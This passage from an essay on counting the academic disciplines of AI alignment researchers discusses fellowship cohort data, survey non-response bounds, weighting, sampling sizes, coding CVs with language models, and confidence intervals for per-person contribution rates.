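The number of philosophers can rise while their share falls. In Anthropic's early count, the two philosophers with doctorates made up 8% of the technical staff. To reach 8% of a staff of 1,680, the company would need about 140. The list of four is surely incomplete, and the recruiter's collection of engineers' résumés may not include philosophers, but missing names alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Philosophers probably make up a smaller share of Anthropic's staff than they once did, even though they appear in the news more often.

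The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed the rules for ChatGPT. It is much more likely that OpenAI asked hundreds of philosophers for their views than that it had hundreds on its payroll, and commenting on a draft does not make someone an alignment researcher.

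The Week also mentions critics who suspect the industry of "ethics-washing", or hiring philosophers to look responsible. Whether or not the critics are right, a company has much more reason to publicise hiring a philosopher than hiring a database engineer. People who learn about the field from the news will therefore tend to overestimate the share of philosophers in it.

It is also hard to tell what these philosophers studied, and for how long. Max DuBoff, a reader of Daily Nous' *NYT* (2026), complained that the New York Times article it discusses, "The Revenge of the Philosophy Major", began with undergraduate degrees and then discussed only people with doctorates. Many more people are bound to have undergraduate degrees in philosophy than doctorates, so a tally that covers one group should be compared with a headcount of the same group.

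Their present work varies too. According to Daily Nous, the article covers some philosophers interested in how models should act towards people, which is close to the centre of alignment, and others interested in the consciousness and welfare of AI systems, which is a separate subject. This makes even a simple share of philosophers hard to state. Dividing the five named at Google DeepMind by McAleese's estimate of 30 safety FTEs there gives 17%. If the company has 100 people on safety instead, the share is 5%, and if only two of the five work on alignment, it falls to 2%.

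## What do fellowship programmes report about their participants' disciplines?

Many people start alignment research in a fellowship, a programme of a few weeks or months in which they take a course or do a project under an experienced researcher. Organisers know exactly who was in each cohort, the group that goes through a programme together, so their counts don't depend on who answers a survey. Most organisers publish some description of the participants. The most detailed count by discipline comes from PIBBSS, which deliberately recruited people from other sciences. MATS and other large programmes mostly publish degree levels or occupations.

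A cohort is part of the *flow* into the field, which is everyone who enters it in a given period. The shares in the earlier examples, such as physicists being 10% of the field, describe the *stock*, which is everyone working in it at a given time. A discipline's share of the flow can differ greatly from its share of the stock because some groups stay longer. If, to use made-up numbers, 20 physicists and 80 machine-learning specialists enter alignment every year, and the physicists stay for two years on average and the others for six, the field will eventually have a steady 20 × 2 = 40 physicists and 80 × 6 = 480 machine-learning specialists. Physicists are then 20% of the people entering but only about 8% of the people working.

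If physicists made 10 of the 40 contributions in a tally, they made about 1.3 times as many per entrant as the machine-learning specialists, but four times as many per person working in the field. The first figure divides contributions by the number of people who ever entered, and the second divides them by years of work. A funder choosing fellows should care more about the first, because someone who leaves after a year has still taken a place.

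Fellowships are large compared with the field. In its report on the winter of 2023–24, MATS compared its roughly 60 scholars with about 500 technical researchers in total, and worried that backing too many mentors with one style of research might steer the whole field. But many fellows leave the field afterwards, and company engineers and professors can enter alignment without a fellowship. Recent cohorts are also a poor match for an existing tally, since people who started in 2026 have had little time to produce influential work.

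### A cohort recruited from other sciences

PIBBSS published approximate counts for the 20 fellows of its first summer, in 2022:

| Fields | Fellows (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Formal philosophy, philosophy of science | 5 |
| Complex systems, network theory, physics, biophysics | 4 |
| Neuroscience, computational cognitive science | 4 |
| Evolutionary biology, genomics, other biology | 3 |
| Economics | 2 |
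| Chemistry | 1 |
| Computational social science | 1 |

Machine learning is missing because PIBBSS was looking for people from other fields. The counts therefore reflect the programme's design and don't show that a quarter of alignment researchers, or even of newcomers, are philosophers. They also depend on who applied. The organisers found it easy to attract philosophers, physicists and brain scientists, harder to attract biologists, and hardest to attract theoretical social scientists such as legal and political theorists.

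Physics shares a row with three other fields, so there could be anywhere from zero to about four physicists. PIBBSS also describes fellows as having "relevant backgrounds" in these fields, which may not be the fields they mainly trained in.

The programme had 18 fellows in 2023 and 12 in 2024, bringing the total over three summers to 50. This agrees with the "around 50 researchers" that PIBBSS mentioned when it invited applications for 2025. The reports on those two summers give no count of fellows by discipline. Nora and Dusan (2024), who organised the second summer, report that PIBBSS had most success in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory. A typical fellow in 2023 was a postdoc or near the end of a doctorate, and the average fellow had about three more years of research experience than in 2022. PIBBSS reports that the 2024 fellows were more senior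 still and that more of their projects dealt with present-day machine-learning systems.

The move towards machine learning was at least partly deliberate. Nora, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until June 2024, wrote in a comment on Ryan's *Why I funded PIBBSS* that she wanted roughly 10–15% of a cohort to be machine-learning people or projects. Above 20%, she would start to worry that the programme was losing its character, especially as MATS already served that group. A machine-learning share of 15% in a PIBBSS cohort would therefore reflect what its leaders wanted, and would be weak evidence of who is entering the field.

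Funders also affect the mix of disciplines. According to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025), Open Philanthropy recommended grants of almost $1.7 million in April 2025 for a PIBBSS summer fellowship for academics. Without such funding, fewer biologists and philosophers would presumably enter alignment, even if they might be good at it. PIBBSS, since renamed Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), again asked for researchers in fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics and political theory in its call for summer 2026.

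The reports on 2023 and 2024 list the fellows' projects, which only sometimes indicate their disciplines. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of army ants, spent the 2023 fellowship on what groups of language models might do that a single model cannot. But Matthew Clarke's 2024 project was on sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying what happens inside a neural network, so anyone classifying fellows by project would have put Clarke under machine learning. Only a remark elsewhere in the report shows that Clarke came from biomedical research.

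The lists also include people whom a narrow definition of alignment researcher would exclude. Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, wrote about using liability law to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, which is governance work. Shaun Raviv used the 2024 fellowship to prepare to write journalism about AI safety.

### Did the fellows from other sciences do well?

The organisers judged that at least 6 to 10 of the first 20 fellows (30–50%) made interesting progress. The work that most excited them included a study of how brains shape their own rewards and an investigation of how easily future AI systems might manipulate people. That seems a good result for three months in an unfamiliar field.

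It can't show whether outsiders do better than machine-learning specialists, because the organisers judged only one group. For a comparison, they would have needed to give the same time and mentoring to a group of machine-learning specialists with similar research experience. The same people would also have needed to judge both groups by the same standard, preferably without knowing who belonged to which. If 8 of 20 specialists had made interesting progress, the outsiders would have done slightly worse if 6 of them had, and slightly better if 10 had, but with groups this small either difference could easily be luck.

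The organisers were applying for money to run the programme again, which gave them a reason to judge the fellows generously. They also didn't publish the successful fellows' disciplines, so the philosophers' success rate can't be compared with the biologists'.

Differences between the MATS and PIBBSS ratings would mostly reflect the different questions that the evaluators answered. MATS mentors evaluated 56 of the 63 scholars in the winter of 2023–24 and predicted that 77% could produce a first-author paper at a top conference within a year, whereas the PIBBSS organisers judged progress already made. Six of the eight PIBBSS mentors who rated their projects' outcomes in 2024 gave them at least 7 out of 10, while the MATS mentors gave an average of 8.1 when asked how strongly they believed that a scholar should receive support to continue.

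MATS could answer the question better with its own data. Its mentors rate scholars on common scales, so it could break down the ratings by what each scholar studied. Some mentors are stricter than others, but comparing scholars who had the same mentor would partly correct for that.

The time limit also matters. Dovetail is a small fellowship in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals. In their first three months, its four fellows wrote explanations and two posts with small original results, but no papers. Their mentor thinks an experimental project can often produce a paper in that time, even if the result is disappointing, while agent foundations takes longer. Philosophers and mathematicians may be more likely to choose theory. If so, anyone who counted papers at the end of a summer would rank them below the experimenters, even if their work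 was just as valuable.

### Degree levels and occupations

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 (46%) answered. MATS reports the respondents' highest degrees (40% bachelor's, 40% master's and 20% doctorates) but not their subjects.

The survey is more useful on what participants do after a fellowship. Of the respondents, 78% were still in alignment: 49% had a job or internship in the field and 29% were doing independent research. Based on the response rate, there were about 156 alumni, of whom about 84 did not answer. The true share still in alignment could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 84 were, to 90%, if all of them were. The share is probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

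Recording disciplines in such a survey would help to connect flow with stock, because it would show which groups tend to stay.

In the 2023–24 winter cohort, 10% of the 63 scholars had a doctorate, or 28% counting those still working towards one. Almost half were students.

The mix of disciplines in that cohort probably depended heavily on the mentors. MATS chose the mentors first and then admitted scholars to suit them, and the mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants. About half of the final presentations were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. If more of the mentors had been theorists, MATS would presumably have admitted more mathematicians. It told applicants that the ideal candidate had done postgraduate-level technical research, for example in computer science, machine learning, mathematics or physics. This may have made philosophers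 more hesitant to apply than physicists.

ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine-learning skills for AI safety, records its participants' degree level and occupation. It reports that seven of the 29 participants in its seventh cohort, in January and February 2026, had a doctorate or were working towards one, and seven were software engineers. In the eighth cohort, in May and June, twelve of the 26 participants had a doctorate or were working towards one, and only one was working as a software engineer. Because the mix can change this much in a few months, a single cohort is a poor guide even to who joins its own programme.

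In its report on the eighth cohort, ARENA mentions participants' expertise in epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, but not how many people had each. ARENA's admissions probably favour some outsiders over others, because they include a test of programming, especially in Python, which a particle physicist is more likely to have used than a philosopher.

Eight of the 26 people in the eighth cohort came from AI safety work or another fellowship, so combining cohorts from different programmes would count some people twice. One respondent to MATS's alumni survey, for instance, had also learned machine-learning skills at ARENA. The course's employment figures also need care, because all six participants who had a full-time AI safety job to go to at the end had secured it before the course began.

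ARENA's surveys do contain a weak hint about how quickly outsiders learn machine learning. Participants rated their own skills out of 10 before and after the course:

| Skill | Seventh cohort | Eighth cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Evaluating language models | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |

Participants in ARENA's eighth cohort rated their own skills lower at the start than those in the seventh did. ARENA attributes this to the cohort's many doctoral researchers from outside AI safety, who it says were especially aware of what they didn't know. The eighth cohort's self-ratings rose about as much as the seventh's in two of the three skills and somewhat less in interpretability, but ARENA had also expanded the curriculum between the two cohorts.

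### Applicants to MATS in 2025 and 2026

More recent figures for MATS come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a website with 31 analyses of applications to five cohorts, the latest in the summer of 2026. The site is not on MATS's own domain and has no named author or publisher. It uses applicants' test scores and mentors' evaluations and makes detailed recommendations for the autumn cohort, so its author was probably working with or for MATS. Without confirmation from MATS, though, the figures are provisional.

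These reports also contain errors. According to the table in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the number of applicants rose from 1,184 in the sixth cohort to 2,210 in the tenth. Between the sixth and ninth cohorts, the share at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28% and the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%, but the accompanying text describes the opposite trend. In the tenth cohort the doctoral share drops to 8%, but the four education levels add up to only 75%. The missing quarter may well include many people with doctorates, so the table can't be used to judge whether applicants in 2026 were less qualified.

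Neither that page nor the site's main findings give a breakdown by discipline. Another page, *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, covers gender and race. But applicants had to describe their backgrounds, and the selection process gave less weight to research experience far from the chosen topic. Someone with access to the applications could therefore count how many physicists or philosophers applied and how many got in. There were more than 2,000 applicants, so a discipline that made up 2% of them would include over 40 people.

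### Programmes that could supply a count

Anthropic runs one of the largest fellowships, where fellows spend four months on an empirical safety project with a mentor from the company. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic mentions successful fellows from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity, and says applicants don't need a doctorate or machine learning experience. Because this list comes from a recruitment notice, it shows who may apply, but not how common each background is.

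The fellows' disciplines would be especially useful to know because so many fellows go on to work in AI safety. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time to work on it. If most of the 200 have finished, that is around 70 people, compared with the 40 FTEs that McAleese estimated for the company's entire safety staff in 2025. A programme like this can change the mix of disciplines among safety researchers within a couple of years.

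Other fellowships publish enough about individuals for someone else to count their disciplines. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* includes short biographies. One fellow, Adam Dionne, was a doctoral student in applied physics at Harvard who modelled the collective behaviour of ants, cells and centipedes, and his project was about safety frameworks for future AI firms. Someone compiling a tally of paper authors could code these biographies by the same rule, which would avoid the mismatch between first and highest degrees. They would need to keep governance fellowships separate. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025), for example, describes fellows from a variety of academic disciplines, but they were studying AI governance.

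The table shows what the main programmes recorded and what a count by discipline would still need.

| Programme | Year | Size | What was recorded | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | 2022 | 20 fellows | Approximate counts for seven groups of fields | Separate count of physicists; disciplines of the successful fellows |
| PIBBSS | 2023 | 18 fellows | Projects, typical seniority | Counts by discipline |
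| PIBBSS | 2024 | 12 fellows | Projects, a few earlier careers | Counts by discipline |
| MATS | Winter 2023–24 | 63 scholars | Degree level, mentors' ratings | Subjects of degrees |
| MATS alumni survey | 2024 | 72 respondents, about 156 alumni | Highest degree, current work, publications | Subjects of degrees; anything about the other 84 or so |
| ARENA 7.0 | 2026 | 29 participants | Degree level, occupation | Subjects of degrees |
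| ARENA 8.0 | 2026 | 26 participants | Degree level, occupation, three examples of fields | Number of people from each field |
| Anthropic fellowship | Since 2025 | More than 200 fellows | Four examples of fields, publication and hiring rates | Number of people from each field |

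## Can these figures be combined into shares for the whole field?

None of the surveys, staff counts or cohorts covers the whole field, and adding them together doesn't give a reliable share, because the result depends heavily on which ones are included. Three of them give something close to a count of physicists. Anthropic's early technical staff included 9 physicists with doctorates among 24 people. The first PIBBSS cohort had at most about 4 among 20. In the survey of AI experts from 2012 and 2013, 10 of 170 people chose "Mathematics/Physics". Together, that makes up to 23 physicists among 214 people, or 11%. The figure is 30% without the survey, which covered AI experts in general, and 7% without Anthropic.

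A combined total would depend mostly on the largest sample, which has the least connection to alignment. The three samples also span about a decade and use different categories: highest degrees, "relevant backgrounds" and a discipline picked from a short list. PIBBSS chose its fellows because they came from outside machine learning.

Adding more recent samples would count some people more than once, and removing the duplicates requires names, which anonymous surveys don't provide. A company researcher who never did a fellowship and doesn't read the forums would still be missing, however many samples of this kind were added.

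### The range that missing answers leave open

Even a single survey says less about a field than it seems to. Suppose that a field has 600 people and 125 of them answer a survey, about as many as answered the one by Berg and colleagues. Suppose also that 40 of the 125 are physicists (an invented number). Physicists are then 32% of the respondents. Their share of the whole field is

share among respondents × response rate + share among non-respondents × non-response rate.

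The survey provides every number in this formula except the share of physicists among the 475 people who did not answer. The field has 40 physicists (6.7%) if none of those people are physicists, and 515 (85.8%) if all of them are. These are the *worst-case bounds*, the lowest and highest shares possible without assuming anything about the people who did not answer. The gap between the bounds always equals the proportion of people who did not answer, here 79 percentage points.

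The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such bounds in 1989. Manski (2026) recounts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that three statisticians had suggested something similar for surveys in 1954, but one of them later decided that the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Manski thinks researchers should report a wide range if that is all the data support. Researchers usually assume instead that the missing answers resemble the observed ones. This produces a single number, but the assumption is rarely believable when people choose whether to take part.

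A larger survey would not help unless a larger proportion of people answered. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) discusses an American election poll that got answers from 1,532 voters after calling more than 113,000. The pollsters reported a margin of error of 2.8 points, which covers only random sampling error. With a response rate of about 1.4%, the worst-case bounds, which assume nothing about the people who didn't answer, are almost 99 points apart.

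Polls are rarely off by nearly as much as worst-case bounds allow, so these bounds can be far too pessimistic. But pollsters can check their methods against election results, and nobody has ever had a true count of alignment researchers' disciplines to check a survey against.

Dominitz and Manski recommend reporting the midpoint of the range if nothing is known about non-respondents, because this minimizes the largest possible error. In the example, the midpoint would mean that 46% of alignment researchers are physicists. Hardly anyone would believe that, so in practice people do know something about non-respondents and can use it.

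A survey like AE Studio's probably overrepresents outsiders. If we assume only that physicists were at least as likely to answer as everyone else, then they are at most 32% of the non-respondents, and their share of the field is between 6.7% and 32%. This assumption is much weaker than treating respondents as typical, but it narrows the range from 79 points to 25. That is still too wide to settle the argument about outsiders, because if physicists made 10 of the 40 contributions in a tally, they made between 0.7 and 4.7 times as many per person as everyone else.

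Unlike totals, ranges from two surveys can also be combined when many people answered both, because each range is valid by itself. Suppose a second survey of the same 600 people gets 300 answers, 60 of them from physicists. Its worst-case bounds are 10% and 60%. The true share must lie within both surveys' ranges, so under the assumption about the first survey, it is between 10% and 32%. This only works if both surveys describe the same field at about the same time and define "physicist" in the same way. The existing counts of alignment researchers don't meet these conditions.

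### What weighting can add

Survey researchers usually try to correct an unrepresentative sample by *weighting*, which means counting some respondents as more people than others. Suppose half of the 600 alignment researchers work at AI companies, but only 25 of the 125 respondents do. Three of those 25 are physicists, as are 37 of the other 100. Each company respondent then counts as 12 people (300 ÷ 25) and each of the others as 3 (300 ÷ 100). The weighted estimate is 3 × 12 + 37 × 3 = 147 physicists, or 24.5% of the field, compared with 32% (40 ÷ 125) without weighting.

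Weighting by career stage works the same way. An analyst who knows the totals for employers and for career stages, but not for each combination, can use *raking*, which adjusts the weights to match one set of totals, then the other, and repeats until they match both.

The 24.5% is correct only if the 275 company researchers who did not answer include the same proportion of physicists as the 25 who did, and if the same is true outside the companies. That may not be the case, since company physicists might be especially keen on surveys about alignment, or too busy to answer them. Knowing where the 475 non-respondents work doesn't narrow the worst-case bounds, since any of them could still be a physicist. Dominitz and Manski also point out that weighting can make the error worse.

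Weighting also makes the estimate less stable. If one more of the 25 company respondents had been a physicist, the estimate would have risen by two percentage points. The 125 respondents provide only as much precision as 80 equally weighted ones would, by the usual formula for unequal weights, which *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) sets out.

Weighting has a mixed record with people who volunteer for surveys. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) tested many methods on online samples of up to 8,000 interviews and compared the results with 24 benchmarks. The average error was 8.4 percentage points without weighting, and no method brought it below 6. The choice of characteristics to weight by mattered more than the statistical method.

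For alignment researchers, the most important characteristic to weight by may be whether they read the forums where AE Studio advertised, but nobody knows how many do, so an analyst can't use it. Rough totals exist for employers. However, none of AE Studio's respondents named Google DeepMind or UK AISI as their employer, and if nobody from a team answered, weighting can't add that team's answers.

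Emailing a known list of researchers would work better than posting a link. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a survey that emailed such a list. Because information was available about everyone contacted, the survey could compare respondents with non-respondents and estimate, separately for each field, how likely each kind of researcher was to answer. The estimates still depended on the assumption that the recorded characteristics explained who answered.

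### Listing the researchers

Someone could get a better count by listing the people in the field and looking up their education, which is public for most researchers. The count would not depend on who answers a survey.

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* provides a list of organisations to start from, but it estimates the number of staff at each one without naming the people, which makes mistakes hard to spot. One reader noticed that the list included Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and McAleese removed the duplicate. A list of names would also show when one person works for two organisations.

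Staff pages are most useful for small non-profits, which often name everyone. Large companies seldom say who works on alignment, and they employ many of the people with machine-learning backgrounds.

Author lists would find many people whom the staff pages of safety organisations miss. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes a project that used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three large machine-learning conferences since 2019. It found 2,328 papers on AI safety, including some on topics such as adversarial robustness that not everyone would count as alignment. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text was available, only 150 were connected to a safety organisation or funder that the project tracked.

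But a count of conference papers leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety work. Only nine of the 2,328 papers are about AI control, which tries to prevent harm from systems that may be misaligned. McAleese estimates that Redwood Research alone has about ten people working in that area.

Grant records are the best source for independent researchers, including those who have never published. But the records miss company staff, and a grant to an organisation may not name the people it funds.

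Comparing the lists gives a rough idea of how many people are missing from all of them. For example, if staff pages provide 400 names and author lists provide 300, with 200 on both, staff pages include two-thirds of the authors. If they also include two-thirds of everyone else in the field, the field has 600 people, and 100 are on neither list. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if the same people tend to be missing from both lists, as company engineers whose work stays internal probably are.

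### How many people to look up

The compiler could then draw names at random from the combined list. If the true share is *p* and the estimate should be within *d* of it with 95% confidence, the number of people needed from a very large field is

*n*₀ = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*².

For a share near 25% and a margin of 5 points, this is 1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 0.05², or about 288. In a field of only *N* people, a sample of that size would already include much of the field, so fewer are enough:

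*n* = *n*₀ ÷ (1 + (*n*₀ − 1) ÷ *N*).

With *N* = 600, the sample needs to be about 195 people. It doesn't have to grow much if the field turns out to be larger. A field of 3,000 would need a sample of about 263.

A sample of 195 works less well for small disciplines. If philosophers are 5% of the field, the sample would include about ten of them, and the estimate of their share could easily be anywhere from 2.5% to 7.5%. Philosophers' contribution rate would be three times as high if calculated from the lower figure as from the higher one.

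Missing CVs can make the shares as uncertain as a small sample does. If the compiler can't find out the disciplines of 20 of the 195 people, the worst-case bounds on a discipline's share are about 10 percentage points apart, before allowing for chance. Writing to those 20 people would probably be a better use of time than looking up another hundred.

MacroPolo, a think tank, tracked where leading AI researchers studied and worked. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes a random sample of 186 papers, with 867 authors in total, from the 2022 NeurIPS conference. MacroPolo used LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources to record each author's universities and employer. Because it sampled papers, someone with five papers had more chances to be included than someone with one, so a headcount of alignment researchers should sample people instead.

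MacroPolo also recorded the same information for all 955 authors whose papers were presented orally at the conference. That is more than McAleese's figure for the entire technical field, so looking up every alignment researcher is practical and would eliminate sampling error. MacroPolo recorded where people studied but not what they studied, and determining their subject takes more judgement.

### Coding the backgrounds

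Before they start, the coders need a written rule for what counts as a person's background, such as the subject of their doctoral thesis or, if they have no doctorate, of their highest completed degree. Two coders should then classify the same people separately, so that the compiler can see how often they agree.

Raw agreement can be misleading because coders agree on some people by chance. If both coders put 70% of people under machine learning, they would agree on 58% of people by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this. If the coders agree on 85% of people, kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That would suggest the rule needs more examples of difficult cases, such as physicists who wrote their thesis on neural networks.

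Even a low error rate can distort the share recorded for a small group. Suppose that 10% of the field are physicists, and that coders miss 5% of them and record 5% of everyone else as physicists. They would record 14% of the field as physicists, 9.5% correctly and 4.5% by mistake. The errors don't cancel out, because non-physicists outnumber physicists nine to one. A compiler who knows the error rates from a carefully checked subset can correct for this.

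### Using language models to code CVs

Language models can now do much of this work. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction*, gave four models the online biographies of 197 Chinese officials and compared the results with a database that trained research assistants had compiled from the same source. The best model scored 7.7 points higher than the assistants on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness, mostly because it found career events they had overlooked. To determine the correct answers, other models checked both the human and model records against the sources. Zhu and colleagues audited part of that check, but it may still have favoured the models somewhat.

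A person needed about 15 minutes per official, which costs $6.25 at $25 an hour, while the best model cost $0.13. When models had to search the web for information about American and other Western politicians, the cost was about $0.15. At those prices, the cost of coding alignment researchers would be roughly:

| Method | People coded | Time for human coders | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human coders, random sample | 195 | 98 hours | $2,440 |
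| Two human coders, everyone | 600 | 300 hours | $7,500 |
| Model with web search, everyone | 600 | None | $90 |
| Model for everyone, two human coders for a sample | 600 | 98 hours | $2,530 |

The last option seems best because it covers the whole field and the human sample shows where the model is wrong. Compiling the list of names would probably take more work than any of these options.

*JobHop v2* (Johary, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real CVs from the public employment service in Flanders. On 200 CVs, the best model scored only 1.1 to 2.7 points below the agreement between different sets of annotations. The models had to copy out jobs, degrees and dates, which is easier than deciding which of three degrees was someone's main training.

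Such judgements may be less reliable. In *High Agreement, Different Stories*, Soria had eight models sort answers to an open survey question into categories. The models agreed with the human consensus on 82–97% of decisions in each category, but they did worse on a measure that weights rare and common categories equally. In a count of alignment researchers, the rare categories would include philosophy and neuroscience.

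Searching the web adds the risk of confusing two people with the same name. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues gave the models each politician's full name, nationality and known offices, but about one in ten of the recorded facts still failed their check. Alignment researchers usually have less written about them than government ministers do. LinkedIn fills some of the gaps, but its members write their own profiles, and it covers some countries much better than others. For example, it covers less than 40% of India's workforce, according to OECD's *LinkedIn data*.

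Famous researchers have longer biographies than obscure ones, so a model is more likely to identify a famous researcher as having studied physics. If the model classifies both the successful researchers and the whole field, it will count too many physicists among the successful relative to the field, even though it applies the same rule to everyone. Restricting the model to CVs and theses would reduce this error.

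### Protecting people in small groups

Many researchers would not want a stranger to publish a file of their education and jobs, even if each fact is already public. Removing names is not enough to keep people anonymous in a field this small. If a file lists one chemist at a five-person organisation, the chemist's colleagues will know who it is.

Johary and colleagues faced the same problem with the Flemish CVs. The employment service masked names and rare terms before handing over the CVs, and the researchers ran the models on their own computers, removed locations and gave dates only to the nearest quarter. For alignment researchers, it would be safer to publish only totals for the whole field and to merge any discipline with fewer than, say, five people into a larger group. The compiler also has to check that readers can't work out a hidden number by subtracting published figures from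 a total.

If the count merges chemistry into "other natural sciences", readers can't compare chemists' contributions with the number of chemists. If the compiler publishes only totals, nobody else can recode the data. The compiler could partly make up for this by publishing separate totals by first degree, highest degree and last job before alignment. People who have tallied contributions by discipline could then use the totals that match their own rule for classifying researchers.

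## How is a contribution rate per person calculated, and how uncertain is it?

In the imaginary field of 1,000 people from the first section, 100 physicists made 10 of the 40 contributions in the tally. Their contribution rate is 10 ÷ 100 = 0.10 per person, and everyone else's is 30 ÷ 900 = 0.033. The *rate ratio* is the first rate divided by the second, here 3.0. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two groups contributed equally per person.

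Dividing by person-years instead of people accounts for how long each person has worked in the field. Epidemiologists do the same with the time each person was under observation. IARC's *Measures of occurrence of disease and other health-related events*, a textbook chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer agency, gives the example of nine people who joined a five-year study at different times. They were observed for a total of 32 person-years, and three fell ill, so the rate was 3 ÷ 32, or 9.4 cases per 100 person-years.

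The same change can matter a lot in alignment. Suppose the 100 physicists have worked in the field for six years on average and the other 900 people for three. The physicists then made 10 contributions in 600 person-years, or 1.7 per 100 person-years, and the others made 30 in 2,700, or 1.1 per 100. The rate ratio falls from 3.0 to 1.5 because the physicists had twice as long to contribute.

IARC also advises researchers to count every case that arose in the study population and none from elsewhere. If a headcount covers people who worked on alignment between 2020 and 2025, the count of contributions should exclude Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014.

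### Calculating the ratio from two shares

Nobody needs to know the size of the field to calculate a rate ratio. Let *p* be a group's share of the contributions and *s* its share of the researchers. If there are *C* contributions and *N* researchers, the group's rate is *pC* ÷ *sN*, and everyone else's is (1 − *p*)*C* ÷ (1 − *s*)*N*. Dividing one by the other cancels *C* and *N*:

rate ratio = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*].

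With *p* = 25% and *s* = 10%, this is (0.25 ÷ 0.75) × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 3.0, as before. The ratio is 1 exactly when *s* equals *p*. The formula also works if *s* is the group's share of person-years. In the last example, physicists worked 600 of the 3,300 person-years, or 18%, which gives 1.5 again.

Epidemiologists use this formula, which they call the screening method, to estimate how well a vaccine works when they have no records of the people who stayed healthy. They need only the vaccinated share of the people who fell ill and the vaccinated share of the population. The vaccine's effectiveness is 1 minus the ratio. *Real-Time Monitoring of the Effectiveness of Six COVID-19 Vaccines* (Horváth, Ferenci and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to Hungary in 2021. Its results were close to those of slower studies that followed individual people, which is some reassurance that two shares can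 be enough.

The method works only if the vaccinated and unvaccinated cases come from the same population, an assumption that *An Assessment of the Screening Method to Evaluate Vaccine Effectiveness* states explicitly. For alignment, this means that *s* must describe the field in which the contributors worked, and both shares must use the same definition of a physicist.

### How much of the ratio could be luck?

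A tally that lists every influential contribution is still subject to chance error, even though nobody drew a sample, because luck affects who has an idea first. For instance, it may depend on who happened to read a particular paper. If history ran again with the same people, physicists might make 7 of the 40 contributions, or 14.

The usual way to allow for this is an exact 95% confidence interval (a Clopper–Pearson interval). For 10 contributions out of 40, it runs from about 13% to 41%. If physicists' underlying share were 13%, they would make 10 or more of the 40 only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 41%, they would make 10 or fewer just as rarely.

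Fay (2022), in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, shows how to turn an interval for a share into one for a rate ratio. For the form with two shares, this amounts to putting each limit into the formula in place of *p*. The results for the 40-contribution tally are:

| Physicists' share of the field (*s*) | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3 | 2.8 to 13.3 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 1.3 to 6.3 |
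| 25% | 1.0 | 0.44 to 2.1 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.22 to 1.05 |

If physicists make up 10% of researchers, their higher contribution rate is probably not due to chance, but their lead could be anywhere from slight to very large. If they make up 25%, the best estimate is that they are as productive as everyone else, but they could also be twice as productive or less than half as productive. If they make up 40%, their estimated rate is half that of everyone else, a difference that could still be due to chance, but only barely.

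Given the interval for *p*, this tally is evidence that physicists do better than others only if they make up less than about 13% of the field, and that they do worse only if they make up more than about 41%. If their share is between those figures, 40 contributions are too few to tell.

Small numbers of events often give inconclusive results even when the difference looks large. In Fay's example, one group has 2 events and another has 9 over a similar amount of time. The first group's rate is about a fifth of the second's, but the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.02 to just over 1.

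All the intervals in the table are calculated as if *s* were known exactly. In the previous section's imaginary survey, physicists could make up anywhere from 6.7% to 32% of the field, and that uncertainty alone puts the ratio between 0.7 and 4.7. With chance error added at both ends, the range becomes 0.3 to 9.8.

### How many contributions would be enough?

Statisticians usually want a study to have 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. Here, detecting a difference means getting a 95% interval that excludes 1.

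The calculation uses the natural logarithm of the rate ratio, which is 0 when the rates are equal. If one group made *a* contributions and the other *b*, the logarithm has a standard error of about √(1/*a* + 1/*b*). For 80% power, the true value has to lie about 2.8 standard errors from 0 (1.96 for the 95% interval plus 0.84 for the power). Rearranging this gives the number of contributions needed to detect a true ratio *R*:

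*n* = 7.85 ÷ [(ln *R*)² × *p* × (1 − *p*)].

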